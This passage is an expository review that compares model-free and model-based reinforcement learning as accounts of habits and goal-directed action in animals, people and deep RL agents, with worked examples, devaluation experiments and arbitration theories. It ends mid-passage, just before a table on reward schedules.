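# Model-free and model-based learning as an account of habits and goals in brains and deep reinforcement learning agents

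## Learning from reward with and without a model of the world

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning from rewards which actions to take. The learner, called an agent, can be an animal, a person or a computer program. Agents can learn from reward in two broad ways. In model-free learning, the agent keeps a running score of how much reward has followed each action and prefers the actions with the highest scores. In model-based learning, it builds a world model, which is knowledge of what follows each action and how rewarding each result is, and uses it to compute which action is best.

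Psychologists draw an older distinction that looks much the same. A habit is an action that a situation triggers through past learning, regardless of what its outcome is now worth. A goal-directed action depends on knowing what outcome the action brings and on how much the agent wants that outcome now. Drummond and Niv illustrate both in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* with someone who has just moved house. She can work out a new route home from the office, but if she is busy talking to a friend on the way, she may well take the turn to her old address.

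In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, that the brain contains both a model-free learner, which produces habits, and a model-based learner, which produces goal-directed actions. Many researchers have since used "model-free" and "habitual" almost interchangeably, and likewise "model-based" and "goal-directed". Whether they should also matters for deep RL agents, which are programs that learn using a neural network. Engineers train most of these agents with model-free algorithms, so if model-free learning and habit were the same thing, those agents would have only habits.

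### A rat, a lever and a food tray

The standard laboratory task, which Daw and colleagues draw as a small tree, puts a hungry rat in a chamber with a lever and a food tray. Pressing the lever drops a pellet into the tray, and the rat then has to enter the tray to eat it. In RL each situation the rat can be in is a state, and this task has four: the start (S0), a pellet lying in the tray (S1), a trial that has ended without food (S2) and a pellet eaten (S3). In both S0 and S1, the rat can press the lever or enter the tray. Pressing the lever in S0 leads to S1, and entering the tray in S1 leads to S3. Entering the tray in S0 or pressing the lever again in S1 leads to S2.

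A reward is a number for how good a state is when the agent reaches it. Here, the reward is 1 for eating a pellet and 0 for everything else. The number depends on the rat as well as the pellet. Dolan and Dayan note in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), for example, that water is worth more to a thirsty animal. A policy is the rule, stored or computed, that gives the agent's action in each state. The best policy here is to press in S0 and enter the tray in S1.

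The rat could not learn that policy from immediate rewards alone, because the press itself yields none. It needs to estimate value, the total future reward it can expect from a state or from an action taken in a state. The press has a reward of 0 but a value of 1, provided the rat then collects the pellet. Model-free and model-based learning are two ways of estimating this value.

### Storing values

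A model-free learner can keep one number for each action in each state and correct it after every step. A common form of the correction, Q-learning, is:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

The agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r and arrived in state s'. Q(s,a) is its current estimate of the value of taking action a in state s. The term max Q(s',a') is the highest of its current estimates for the actions a' available in s', or 0 if the trial is over. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards (with γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for nine-tenths as much). The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old value on the left.

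The term in square brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward the agent had predicted. The value rises when things go better than predicted, making the error positive, and falls when they go worse. The max term is the agent's own estimate for the next state, which stands in for rewards that have not arrived yet, so the agent can learn something about a press before the trial ends.

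In this example, α = 0.5, γ = 1, every value starts at 0, and the rat presses, enters the tray and eats on three trials in a row. The press comes first, so the learner updates the value of pressing first.

| Trial | Prediction error after the press | Value of the press | Prediction error after the tray entry | Value of the tray entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
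| 2 | 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

The value of the press stays at zero on the first trial because the learner updates it before the rat eats, when a pellet in the tray still has no value. On the second trial, the press leads to a state whose best action has a value of 0.5, and the learner adds half of that to the value of the press, raising it to 0.25. With more trials, both values approach 1. The value of the press reaches about 0.69 on the fourth trial and 0.99 by the tenth.

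To act, the rat only has to compare stored numbers. After three trials pressing in S0 stands at 0.5 and entering the tray in S0 at 0, so it presses. That 0.5 is a cached value, a single number with no record of which outcome it came from. Sugar water that the rat liked equally well would have left the same 0.5 behind. (Some model-free methods do without values and adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely when reward follows it. They have no record of the outcome either.)

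### Computing values

A model-based learner takes different things away from the same trials. It records which state followed which action and what reward each state brought. When it needs a value, it works one out:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) [R(s') + γ max Q(s',a')]

P(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', according to the learner's world model. R(s') is the model's reward for s', and Σ sums over all possible next states. The bracketed expression resembles the one in the model-free update, but the learner calculates it from its knowledge of the task when choosing an action.

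In the lever task every transition is certain, so each sum has one term. Entering the tray in S1 leads to S3, which is worth 1 and has nothing after it, so the action is worth 1 + 0 = 1. Pressing in S0 leads to S1, which is worth 0 in itself but allows an action worth 1, so pressing is worth 0 + 1 = 1. This is planning, which means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of possible future actions.

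A learner that took its observations at face value could have done this sum after one rewarded trial, when the cached value of the press was still 0. The model-based learner that Daw and colleagues simulated needs more experience to become confident, because it starts by treating all transitions as equally likely. It still learns more from each trial than a model-free learner does, because any new observation immediately affects the values it computes for every state.

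Model-based planning can require a lot of computation. Ten successive choices between two actions make 1,024 possible sequences, and Drummond and Niv point out that an agent that leaves some of them out may get the value wrong. A model-free agent looks up a cached value in one step, however long the sequence.

### Making the food worthless

While the rat is away from the lever, an experimenter can make the food less valuable to it by feeding it pellets until it wants no more, or by letting it eat some and then making it ill. Psychologists call this outcome devaluation, and they use it to test whether the rat stops pressing the lever that earned the food.

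For a model-based learner, R(S3) drops from 1 to 0. The next time it plans, it computes the value of entering the tray as 0 + 0 = 0, and so the value of pressing the lever as 0 + 0 = 0. The value of pressing has gone from 1 to 0 at once, though pressing has never brought the rat something it did not want.

The cached values stay the same because the update changes an action's value only when the agent takes that action, and the rat has neither pressed nor entered the tray since the food went bad. The value of pressing is still 0.5, so a rat that relies on cached values will press. Nor could the rat correct this value by thinking about it. A cached value is a sum of expected rewards, and Drummond and Niv explain that the algorithm does not store the breakdown of the sum, so the rat cannot subtract the part that came from pellets.

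New experience would lower the value of pressing the lever, but slowly. Suppose the lever kept delivering pellets that the rat no longer wanted. On the first such trial, the value of pressing would rise to about 0.69, because pressing leads to entering the tray, which still has a value of 0.875. The value of pressing would not fall below its starting point until the third trial, when it would reach 0.39.

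If pellets kept coming during the test, a model-free rat would learn that pressing leads to something worthless, and after enough presses nobody could tell it from a planner. Experimenters therefore run the test in extinction, delivering no outcomes at all. The rats can still learn, because a press that brings no pellet produces a negative prediction error. With the numbers above, one such press would cut the cached value from 0.5 to 0.25. To account for this, experimenters compare rats whose food was devalued with rats that had the same training and still like the food. Neither group gets pellets during the test, so a difference between them, especially early on, has to come from what they already know about the food. Rats show both the model-free and the planning pattern, depending among other things on how long they trained.

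### Thorndike's bonds and Tolman's maps

Long before anyone wrote down these equations, psychologists were arguing about what an animal stores when it learns. Edward Thorndike studied cats that had to work a catch to get out of a box. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) stated a law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those soon followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur in it, while discomfort weakens the connection. He defined a satisfying state by the animal's behavior, as one that it does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about. The delay before satisfaction matters a great deal. If turning a button opened one box after a second and another after five hundred seconds, he expected a cat to form the habit quickly in the first box and almost certainly never in the second.

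Thorndike also proposed a law of exercise, by which repetition alone strengthens a connection, and he claimed that the two laws account for all learning, including imitation. In his analysis, a man who takes off his hat in church when he sees others do it has one habit that leads from the sight to the thought of taking off his hat, and another that leads from the thought to the act.

On this view, satisfaction strengthens the bond between situation and response and then has no further role. The cat acquires a tendency to turn the button but need not know that turning it leads to food. Drummond and Niv treat model-free learning as the formal version of Thorndike's theory. This seems right for the law of effect, but it leaves out the law of exercise. A thousand unrewarded repetitions would leave a Q-learner's value at 0, whereas Thorndike thought that an indifferent response made often might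 become more firmly connected than a satisfying one made rarely.

Edward Tolman, a psychologist who studied rats in mazes, thought this account was too simple. Its defenders compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Tolman held that a rat learning a maze forms a cognitive map of it and uses the map to find its way. His best-known evidence was latent learning, which happens without reward and shows only later. In an experiment that Hugh Blodgett published in 1929, some rats found food at the end of a maze from the first trial, while others explored the same maze without food and seemed to learn little. Once food appeared for the second group, they quickly caught up.

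A purely model-free account has trouble explaining this. When all rewards and values are 0, every prediction error is 0, so a Q-learner that has explored the maze for days has the same values as one that has never been inside. A model-based learner learns transitions at every step, whether or not it finds food. When food appears, it adds that reward to its model and can then compute a value for every turn in the maze.

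Dolan and Dayan describe a lever-pressing version of the effect. Two groups of rats, thirsty but not short of salt, learned to press a lever, one group for water and the other for a sodium solution. Experimenters later deprived both groups of salt and tested them in extinction. The rats that had earned the sodium solution pressed more. Saltiness had been irrelevant during learning, so it is hard to see how a cached value could have reflected it, and the rats must have kept some record of what the lever delivered. Tolman's view also drew support from rats that hesitated at a junction and looked back and forth between the paths. Rats that did this more were better learners, and the behaviour faded with practice, which some researchers took as a sign that the rats were searching the map less and choosing more automatically.

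Mazes are poor test cases, however. Dolan and Dayan caution that navigation may rely on special mechanisms for geometry, or that a rat may simply approach places it associates with food, regardless of what approaching them achieves. Partly for these reasons, later researchers pursued the dispute with lever-pressing experiments instead.

### Dickinson's two criteria

Later work takes its definitions from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues, who count an action as goal-directed if it meets two criteria. The belief criterion is that the animal acts on knowledge that the action causes the outcome. The desire criterion is that the animal wants the outcome at the time. Dickinson and Omar Pérez, in *Actions and Habits* (2018), match each criterion to a procedure. Changing the value of the outcome tests for desire. The belief criterion also requires that the resulting change in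 behaviour come about through the relation between this action and this outcome.

The extra requirement is needed because a rat might press less after its food is devalued for a simpler reason, such as that a chamber it associates with food no longer excites it. One remedy is to train two actions for two foods, such as a lever press for one and a chain pull for the other, and then devalue only one food. A general loss of excitement should reduce both actions, while knowledge of what each action brings should reduce only the action that earns the devalued food. Experimenters can also test the causal link directly by making the food just as available without a press as with one, which should slow a rat that presses because pressing causes food.

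Useful behaviour can easily fail the belief criterion. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and that pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then made pecking cancel the food, and the pecking died out. Without pecks, the signal again came before food, so the pigeon started pecking again. It went through two full cycles in forty trials. The pigeon presumably wanted food throughout, but whether it pecked did not depend in any sensible way on how pecking affected the food supply.

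*GOALIATH*, a 2021 theory of goal-directed behaviour, argues that the criteria include more theory than a definition of a goal needs. Heyes and Dickinson had already given a reason for strict criteria. People readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, even when a sunflower turns toward the sun, and such an explanation means little unless we can specify when it would be wrong.

The criteria define habit by exclusion, as any learned action that fails to meet both. In a devaluation experiment, the evidence for habit is usually that rats whose food was devalued behave no differently from the others. But an experiment can also find no difference because it used too few rats or did not really spoil the food.

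### Why the match is a hypothesis

Psychologists define habits and goal-directed actions by whether the behaviour changes when the value of the outcome or the effect of the action changes. The terms model-free and model-based describe algorithms, according to what a learner stores and computes. Equating habit with model-free learning and goal-directed action with model-based learning is therefore a hypothesis about what produces the behaviour. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues recount how researchers adapted ideas from RL to a distinction that already existed in the study of animal learning.

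The hypothesis is attractive because it predicts the effects of devaluation so neatly, but inferring the algorithm from behaviour is less secure than predicting behaviour from the algorithm. A model-based learner can fail the devaluation test. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that work for sucrose solution when hungry and are then made thirsty. The switch changes their behaviour only if they have already had a chance to consume the sucrose while thirsty. A model-based learner would behave the same way if its world model did not yet include the value of sucrose to a thirsty rat. It would plan correctly from an outdated value, and an observer might well attribute its pressing to habit.

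A model-free learner can also pass the devaluation test if its states include its own hunger and it has had plenty of practice at the lever both hungry and full. It will have cached a high value for pressing when hungry and a low one for pressing when full, so it stops pressing when it is fed until full, without predicting anything about pellets. The test must therefore change the outcome's worth in a way that the animal has not already experienced while performing the action.

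Some learners may also fit neither description. Drummond and Niv mention an agent that recalls a particular past episode, preferably one that ended well, and repeats what it did then. They think the brain probably uses such a method, and that it is most appropriate when an agent has too little experience of a task for either kind of RL to estimate values reliably.

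## The theory that habits are model-free and plans are model-based

A rat that learned in both ways would sometimes get two different values for the same action. After an experimenter spoils its food, for example, the value of pressing the lever is 0 when the rat computes it by planning, but the cached value is as high as before. Some process must determine which value the rat acts on, and researchers call it arbitration.

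The 2005 theory is mainly about arbitration. Experimenters had already found that moderately trained rats press less for a food they no longer want, while overtrained rats, which have practised far longer than learning requires, keep pressing. But overtrained rats that had learned two actions for two different foods still responded less for the food they no longer wanted. Daw and colleagues proposed a single rule to account for all these results: the brain relies on whichever learner is more certain of the value. They contrasted this with a view from economics in which an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. In their theory, both learners pursue the same rewards, and the habit is sometimes the more accurate guide to them.

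### Relying on the more certain value

In this theory, the model-based learner is called tree search, because the possible futures it examines branch like a tree, and the model-free learner is called a cache. Both learn in parallel from the same trials. They keep a probability distribution over what each true value might be, whereas the learners in the lever example kept a single number for each value. The mean is the learner's estimate, and the variance is its uncertainty.

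For each action in each state, the simulated rat uses the mean from the learner with the smaller variance. It then chooses among actions with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is this mean and β sets how strongly the rat favours the best action. Devaluing the food therefore makes pressing less likely only if the value of pressing comes from tree search.

Uncertainty here means ignorance, which is different from risk. A lever that delivers a reward half the time is risky, but a learner that knows the probability is one half is not uncertain about it.

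Both learners start with no knowledge of the task and are designed for tasks that may change without warning. Old observations therefore gradually lose their relevance, and neither learner's estimates ever become completely certain. This shortage of useful data affects the model-free learner more, because information about the pellet changes its estimate of the lever press's value only gradually.

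Tree search has a different weakness, the errors caused by leaving out some of the branches. Daw and colleagues modeled these errors as noise that accumulates with each step of the search, while the cache has almost none of this noise.

Some invented variances show how the theory's predictions follow. Suppose each step of search adds 0.003 to the variance, and evaluating a press takes two steps while evaluating an entry to the food tray takes one.

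| Action and training | Tree: uncertainty from limited data | Tree: noise from search | Tree: total | Cache: total | Value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press, moderate training | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.035 | Tree |
| Press, overtraining | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.007 | Cache |
| Tray entry, overtraining | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.006 | Tree |
| Press, overtraining, two actions for two foods | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.014 | Tree |

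Early in training the shortage of data matters most, which favours the tree. With practice both learners get more data, but the noise in the tree's search does not shrink, so the cache takes control of the lever press. Entering the tray is only one step from the food, so the search is less noisy and the tree can keep control of that action indefinitely. With two actions and two foods, the rat spreads its experience over more states and actions. Each value then rests on fewer recent observations, as it did early in training, so the tree keeps its advantage.

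### What the simulations showed

Daw and colleagues' simulations produced this pattern. In the one-lever task, averaged over 250 runs, tree search gave more certain estimates for pressing the lever at first, and the cache gave more certain ones later. For entering the tray, tree search's estimates remained more certain. In a version with a lever and a chain that earned different foods, averaged over 1,000 runs, tree search stayed in control of both the distant and the near actions. Devaluation changed the simulated rats' choices wherever tree search was in control and had no effect where the cache was.

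That last result follows from the design, because cached values cannot respond to devaluation. What the simulations add is an account of when control should pass from one learner to the other, and it is to the theory's credit that a single rule covers training, distance from the food and the number of actions. (The evidence on distance was thin, as Daw and colleagues acknowledged.)

But the account depends heavily on the search noise, which Daw and colleagues added by hand. Without this noise, tree search would always be the more certain learner and no habit would form. Too much noise would make the cache take over tray entry as well. In the invented example, the full pattern appears only if each step adds between 0.0025 and 0.004 of noise. Those limits don't apply to real rats, but they show that the theory works only if the noise is about the right size, and nobody had measured it. Daw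 and colleagues presented the simulations as a unifying explanation of rather qualitative data and did not try to fit exact response rates.

The theory makes other simplifying assumptions. It treats the two learners as strictly separate, although the brain circuits proposed for them are closely interconnected. The simulated rat makes one choice at a time, while real rats press the lever freely at their own pace. The theory also assumes that habits rest on stored values, which some later theories contradict.

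The theory makes predictions beyond the data it was built on. Doing other demanding mental work at the same time should discourage tree search, while unexpected changes in the task should favour it because they leave little relevant data. Caching should do relatively well where one state can lead at random to any of several others, and tree search should do relatively well where several states lead to the same one.

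Rats had to taste sucrose while thirsty before thirst affected how hard they worked for it. Daw and colleagues suggested that the taste makes tree search's estimate of the sucrose's value more certain, rather than changing the estimate, and that behavior then depends on tree search instead of the cache. If they are right, a rat with a brain lesion that disables the cache should adjust how hard it works when thirsty without tasting the sucrose first.

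### When is it worth stopping to think?

In the 2005 theory, both learners finish their calculations before the rat compares their uncertainties. Tree search therefore runs even when the rat ends up using the cached value, so the theory predicts that practice will not make decisions faster. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, objected that practice does make decisions faster. People respond faster once they have learned a task, and rats in mazes stop hesitating at junctions with practice.

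Their alternative is to decide whether to search before searching. The benefit of searching is what they call the value of perfect information, which is how much reward the animal could expect to gain by learning an action's exact value. The cost is the reward it could have earned in the meantime. The animal deliberates about action a in state s if

VPI(s,a) > R̄τ

where VPI is the value of perfect information, R̄ is the average reward per unit of time and τ is the time that deliberation takes.

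Suppose a rat's cached value for the left lever is 0.6 and, as far as the rat knows, the right lever is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.7. Learning the right lever's true value would change the rat's choice only if that value were 0.7, and the rat would then gain 0.1. The information is therefore worth half of that, 0.05. If deliberating takes two seconds and the rat usually earns 0.01 per second, it forgoes only 0.02 and should deliberate. If it usually earns 0.05 per second, it forgoes 0.10 and should act on the cached values. If the left lever were worth 0.9, nothing the rat could learn about the right one would change its choice, so deliberating would not be worthwhile at any rate of reward.

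In simulations by Keramati and colleagues, agents with 40 training trials responded immediately to devaluation, while agents with 240 trials did not. The agents with 240 trials had stopped deliberating after roughly 100, but they started again some time after devaluation because the test delivered no food. Without food, average reward fell, so time spent deliberating forfeited less reward. The cached values of the available actions also drew closer together, which made information more valuable. An overtrained animal should therefore start to hesitate again partway through the test, which the 2005 theory does not predict because it assumes fixed noise.

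The theories also disagree about animals that can choose freely between two actions. Keramati and colleagues compared their theory's predictions with those of the 2005 theory and of Dickinson's account, in which an action stays goal-directed as long as the animal experiences a correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. The table shows the kind of control each predicts after overtraining.

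| Available actions | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions, same outcome | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two actions, different outcomes of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two actions, different outcomes of clearly different value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

Data existed for the first and third rows, where all three theories agree. Keramati and colleagues knew of no test of the other two.

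Their rule makes its own awkward assumption, that deliberation always finds the correct value. This is reasonable for a rat that knows the task and has just learned that its food is bad. But at the very start of learning, under the same rule, an animal should deliberate because its cached values are so uncertain, even though it doesn't yet know anything it could use to deliberate. They acknowledge this and argue that the phase is short.

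### Adding a cost for effort

Thinking takes effort as well as time, and people avoid effortful tasks unless the reward is large enough. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) proposes that the brain tracks how much reward each kind of control has earned in the current task, subtracts a penalty for effort from the model-based total, and favours whichever has the higher net value.

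Their evidence comes from a game about space travel. Each trial shows one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple planet, where the player collects treasure. The amount of treasure on each planet drifts over time. A player who finds a lot of treasure on the red planet should prefer the red-bound ship in either pair. Model-free learning raises only the value of the ship the player took, so the find doesn't affect the choice when the other pair comes up.

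People who relied more on model-based control earned more reward in this game, with a correlation of 0.55 across 184 people. In the better-known two-step task, where chance partly determines where a choice leads, the correlation was only 0.10 across 197 people, and simulated agents also gained nothing by planning.

The experimenters then announced at the start of some trials that rewards would be worth five times as much. Players of the spaceship game became more model-based on those trials, but people doing the original two-step task did not. If people simply thought harder when more was at stake, both groups should have become more model-based, so people seem to have put in the extra effort only in the task where it earned them more reward.

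Kool and colleagues argue that neither earlier rule explains the effect of stakes. Their argument is convincing for the 2005 rule, since multiplying the rewards does not make either learner's predictions more reliable. It is less convincing for Keramati and colleagues' rule, because if rewards are five times larger on one trial, the value of information could also be five times larger, while the average reward over many trials hardly changes. The original two-step task would be stronger evidence against that rule, since the same reasoning predicts an increase there that did not occur.

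Another objection is that deciding whether to think also takes thought, so a rule that requires much calculation defeats its own purpose. Keramati and colleagues reply that the quantity they use can be calculated quickly. Kool and colleagues instead propose that the brain learns the net value of each kind of control from experience, through something like model-free learning. On this view, uncertainty still matters, but only because it affects the benefits and drawbacks of each kind of control. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes the research in the same way.

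### Can people learn when planning pays?

If people learn the value of planning from experience, their experience should affect how much they plan later. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested this with the spaceship game. For the first 125 trials, the pair of ships stayed the same from one trial to the next 80% of the time for one group of students, and changed 80% of the time for the other. Planning is more useful when the pair keeps changing, because players repeatedly have to apply what they learned from one ship to another. In simulations, more model-based agents earned more reward when the pair changed often (a correlation of 0.17), but there was no reliable relationship when the pair usually stayed the same.

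Both groups then played another 125 trials in which the pair changed half the time. Nobody told them about the frequencies in either phase. To measure their strategies in this second phase, the researchers fitted a learning model that blends the two kinds of value:

Q = wQ_MB + (1 − w)Q_MF

Q_MB is the model-based value, Q_MF is the model-free value and w is the weight on Q_MB. The 2005 theory uses one value or the other, while this model mixes them. Among the 140 students in the analysis, the average weight was 0.79 in the group that had seen frequent changes and 0.67 in the group that had seen frequent repetition. The difference was statistically significant but fairly small, at 0.4 standard deviations.

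A more direct analysis did not confirm this result. The researchers had expected the groups to differ in how the previous reward affected the next choice when the pair changed and when it repeated, but they found no such difference, so the only evidence for the effect is the fitted weight. No group had an even mixture of changes and repetitions throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether frequent changes encouraged planning or frequent repetition discouraged it. Even if the effect is real, it may have a cause other than arbitration. Students who saw frequent changes had more practice at relating the two pairs, which may have made planning easier for them. Held and colleagues themselves acknowledge that behaviour that looks model-free in such a task may come from an inaccurate world model.

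### Using a model to train the cache

Under all these rules, model-based and model-free learning compete. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed an architecture called Dyna in which the two cooperate. The agent learns a world model, uses it to simulate experiences, and updates its cached values from the simulations just as it would from real events. When it has to act, it looks up a cached value.

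The rat from the lever example had cached values of 0.5 for pressing and 0.875 for entering the tray when its food went bad. Suppose it now rests, and its world model includes the fact that the pellets are worthless. It simulates entering the tray and getting a reward of 0, which halves the value of entering to about 0.44. Then it simulates pressing, which moves the value of pressing halfway towards 0.44, to about 0.47. After five rounds of this, the value of pressing is about 0.08. The rat will now pass a devaluation test, even though it has not touched the lever during these rounds and does no planning at the moment of choice.

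Kool and colleagues explain that Dyna is attractive because it keeps the quick decisions of model-free learning but gets many of the examples it needs from simulation, which it can run whenever the agent is idle. If the simulations are inaccurate, the cached values will be wrong.

Gershman, Markman and Otto tested the idea in people in 2014. According to Kool and colleagues, participants learned a simple two-step decision problem in which action A was better than action B in the first state. Later, without returning to the first state, they learned information about the states that followed which implied that B was now better. A purely model-free learner would still prefer A. From four such experiments, in which some participants also had to do a second task at the same time, the researchers concluded that cached values control the choice and that people use a model to retrain those values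 beforehand. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* addresses the same idea, that replaying memories between decisions can do part of the evaluation in advance.

### Storing where actions lead

The successor representation takes another route between the two. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, and keeps this separate from how rewarding each state is. The value of a state is then

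V(s) = Σ M(s,s')R(s')

R(s') is the reward in state s', and the sum runs over all states. M(s,s') is the expected number of visits to s' for an agent that starts in s and follows its current policy, with later visits counting for less:

M(s,s') = E[Σ γᵗ I(sₜ = s') | s₀ = s]

E means the expected value, t counts steps from the start, and I(sₜ = s') is 1 if the agent is in s' at step t and 0 otherwise. As before, γ is the discount factor. The count includes the starting state, so a reward two steps away is discounted twice.

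Suppose state 1 always leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which contains $10, while state 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which contains $1. With γ = 0.9, the stored counts for state 1 are 1 for itself, 0.9 for state 3 and 0.81 for state 5. Its value is therefore 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. By the same calculation, state 2 is worth 0.81.

Now suppose the rewards are swapped, and the agent learns this by starting from states 3 and 4. It changes R(5) to 1 and R(6) to 10. The next time it evaluates state 1, it gets 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, which is correct even though it has not returned to state 1. Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same and the paths are swapped, so that state 3 now leads to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. Starting from states 3 and 4, the agent updates the counts for those two states. But the counts for state 1 still include 0.81 visits to state 5, so the agent still values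 state 1 at 8.1.

| Learner | Values of states 1 and 2 after the rewards swap | Values after the paths swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.81 and 8.1 (correct) | 0.81 and 8.1 (correct) |
| Successor representation | 0.81 and 8.1 (correct) | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong) |
| Cached values | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong) | 8.1 and 0.81 (wrong) |

An agent can learn these counts with the same kind of update that a model-free learner uses for values. When it leaves a state, it adds one visit to that state to the discounted visits it predicts from the next state, compares the total with its earlier prediction, and corrects the stored counts by part of the difference. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* concludes that choices which look model-based may come from a model-free learning rule applied to a richer description of the agent's situation.

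The counts also summarize a world model. *Reward Bases* shows that M = I + γT + γ²T² + … , where I is now the identity matrix and T is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the current policy. A model-based learner keeps T and works through the steps when it needs a value. The successor representation stores only the total, so choosing is quick, but the learner can't change one step and see what follows.

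### Do people adjust better to new rewards than to new paths?

An experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) closely matches this example. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) describes its design. Participants first learned two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later parts of the sequences, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they said which starting image they preferred.

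People did much better than chance after both kinds of change, which rules out an account based purely on cached values. But they fell well short of perfect, and did slightly better after changes in reward than after changes in the sequence. A mixture of planning and cached values explains the errors but doesn't obviously explain the difference between the two kinds of change. Momennejad and colleagues proposed that people instead mix planning with a successor representation.

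The asymmetry was small and has other possible explanations. A planner that learns new rewards faster than new transitions would also show it. Giallanza and colleagues reproduced it in simulations without a successor representation. Their agent stores individual experiences with their context and judges a new situation by recalling similar experiences.

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) used a further test to separate some of these possibilities. Participants had learned to avoid a place because it led to nothing, and the experiment then put a large new reward there. An agent using a standard successor representation should miss the reward, because it multiplies the reward by the number of visits it expects to make there, which is nearly zero. A planner should find the reward even if it learns about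 transitions slowly.

The clearest results come from 130 light drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for hidden cash. They adjusted well when rewards changed, including the reward in the place they had been avoiding. When the paths changed, they switched no more often than they did by mistake in a control condition. This difference between reward changes and path changes was much larger than in the 2017 experiment, but the participants' adjustment to the reward in the avoided place was evidence against the standard successor representation that the researchers had expected to find.

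Musial and colleagues then looked for other explanations that would fit. One was a planner that learns transitions more slowly than rewards. Another was a successor representation that counts the visits an agent would make if it chose at random, so that places it normally avoids still have counts. A version that kept counts for only a few important states fitted slightly better than the planner, and adding some model-free learning improved the fit further. The researchers favour this mixture, but they arrived at it only after seeing the results, and they say the data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

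People may also adjust how much they rely on such summaries. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, found that participants combined model-based learning with the successor representation, in a mixture that varied from person to person. When the researchers changed the task to make long-range summaries less useful, participants relied on them less. This again looks like arbitration, but between two methods that both use knowledge about the future rather than simple cached values.

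### A matter of degree

An agent can also plan a few steps ahead and use cached values for the steps after that. Daw and colleagues noted that this is common practice in RL and suggested that the brain could do the same, deciding at each step whether searching further is worth the effort. The depth of planning can range from no steps, which is ordinary caching, to planning to the end, which is full tree search.

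If the rat with the spoiled food searches one step ahead, it predicts that pressing will bring a pellet into the tray. It then looks up the cached value of entering the tray, which is still 0.875, so it presses. If it searches two steps ahead, it also predicts that entering the tray leads to the worthless pellet, so it stops pressing. The rat uses the same world model in both cases, but a devaluation test would classify it as habitual in the first and goal-directed in the second.

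An agent using the successor representation passes the same test without step-by-step planning, because devaluation changes a reward but not where actions lead. A Dyna agent passes if it has had time to replay simulated experience. When an animal stops working for a devalued food, it therefore shows that knowledge of the outcome has influenced its action, as Dickinson's criteria require, without showing how. To find out whether the animal searched a world model, an experimenter would also need to change where actions lead, or control how much time the animal has to think before the test.

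## Devaluation and brain lesion experiments in animals

Daw and colleagues designed their theory to explain a small set of experiments on rats, so the case for linking habit to cached values depends on how experimenters showed that overtraining makes rats insensitive to devaluation, and on how reliably overtraining has this effect.

### Spoiling one of two foods

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether rats know which food their lever presses earn. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and others an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but without receiving food, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the others.

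Using a second food rules out some simpler explanations. Both groups had learned an aversion, so a general effect of the procedure should have slowed them equally. In one of the two experiments, the foods alternated within each session, so the rats had encountered both in the same surroundings. Later tests, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have kept some record of which food the lever delivered, so they were not relying on cached values alone.

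The following year, Adams reported that this knowledge stops affecting behaviour after enough practice. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 rewards pressed about as much as rats that still liked the food.

### Paying by the press or by the clock

The effect of devaluation also depends on the rule for delivering food during training. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of presses. For example, each press might have a 1 in 20 chance of earning a pellet. On an interval schedule, a pellet might become available after a minute on average, and the next press collects it. Earlier presses earn nothing. In 1983 Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that devaluation reduced pressing in rats trained on a ratio schedule but had little effect in rats trained on an interval schedule.

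The table shows how many pellets a minute a rat would earn on these two schedules if it pressed at random moments.

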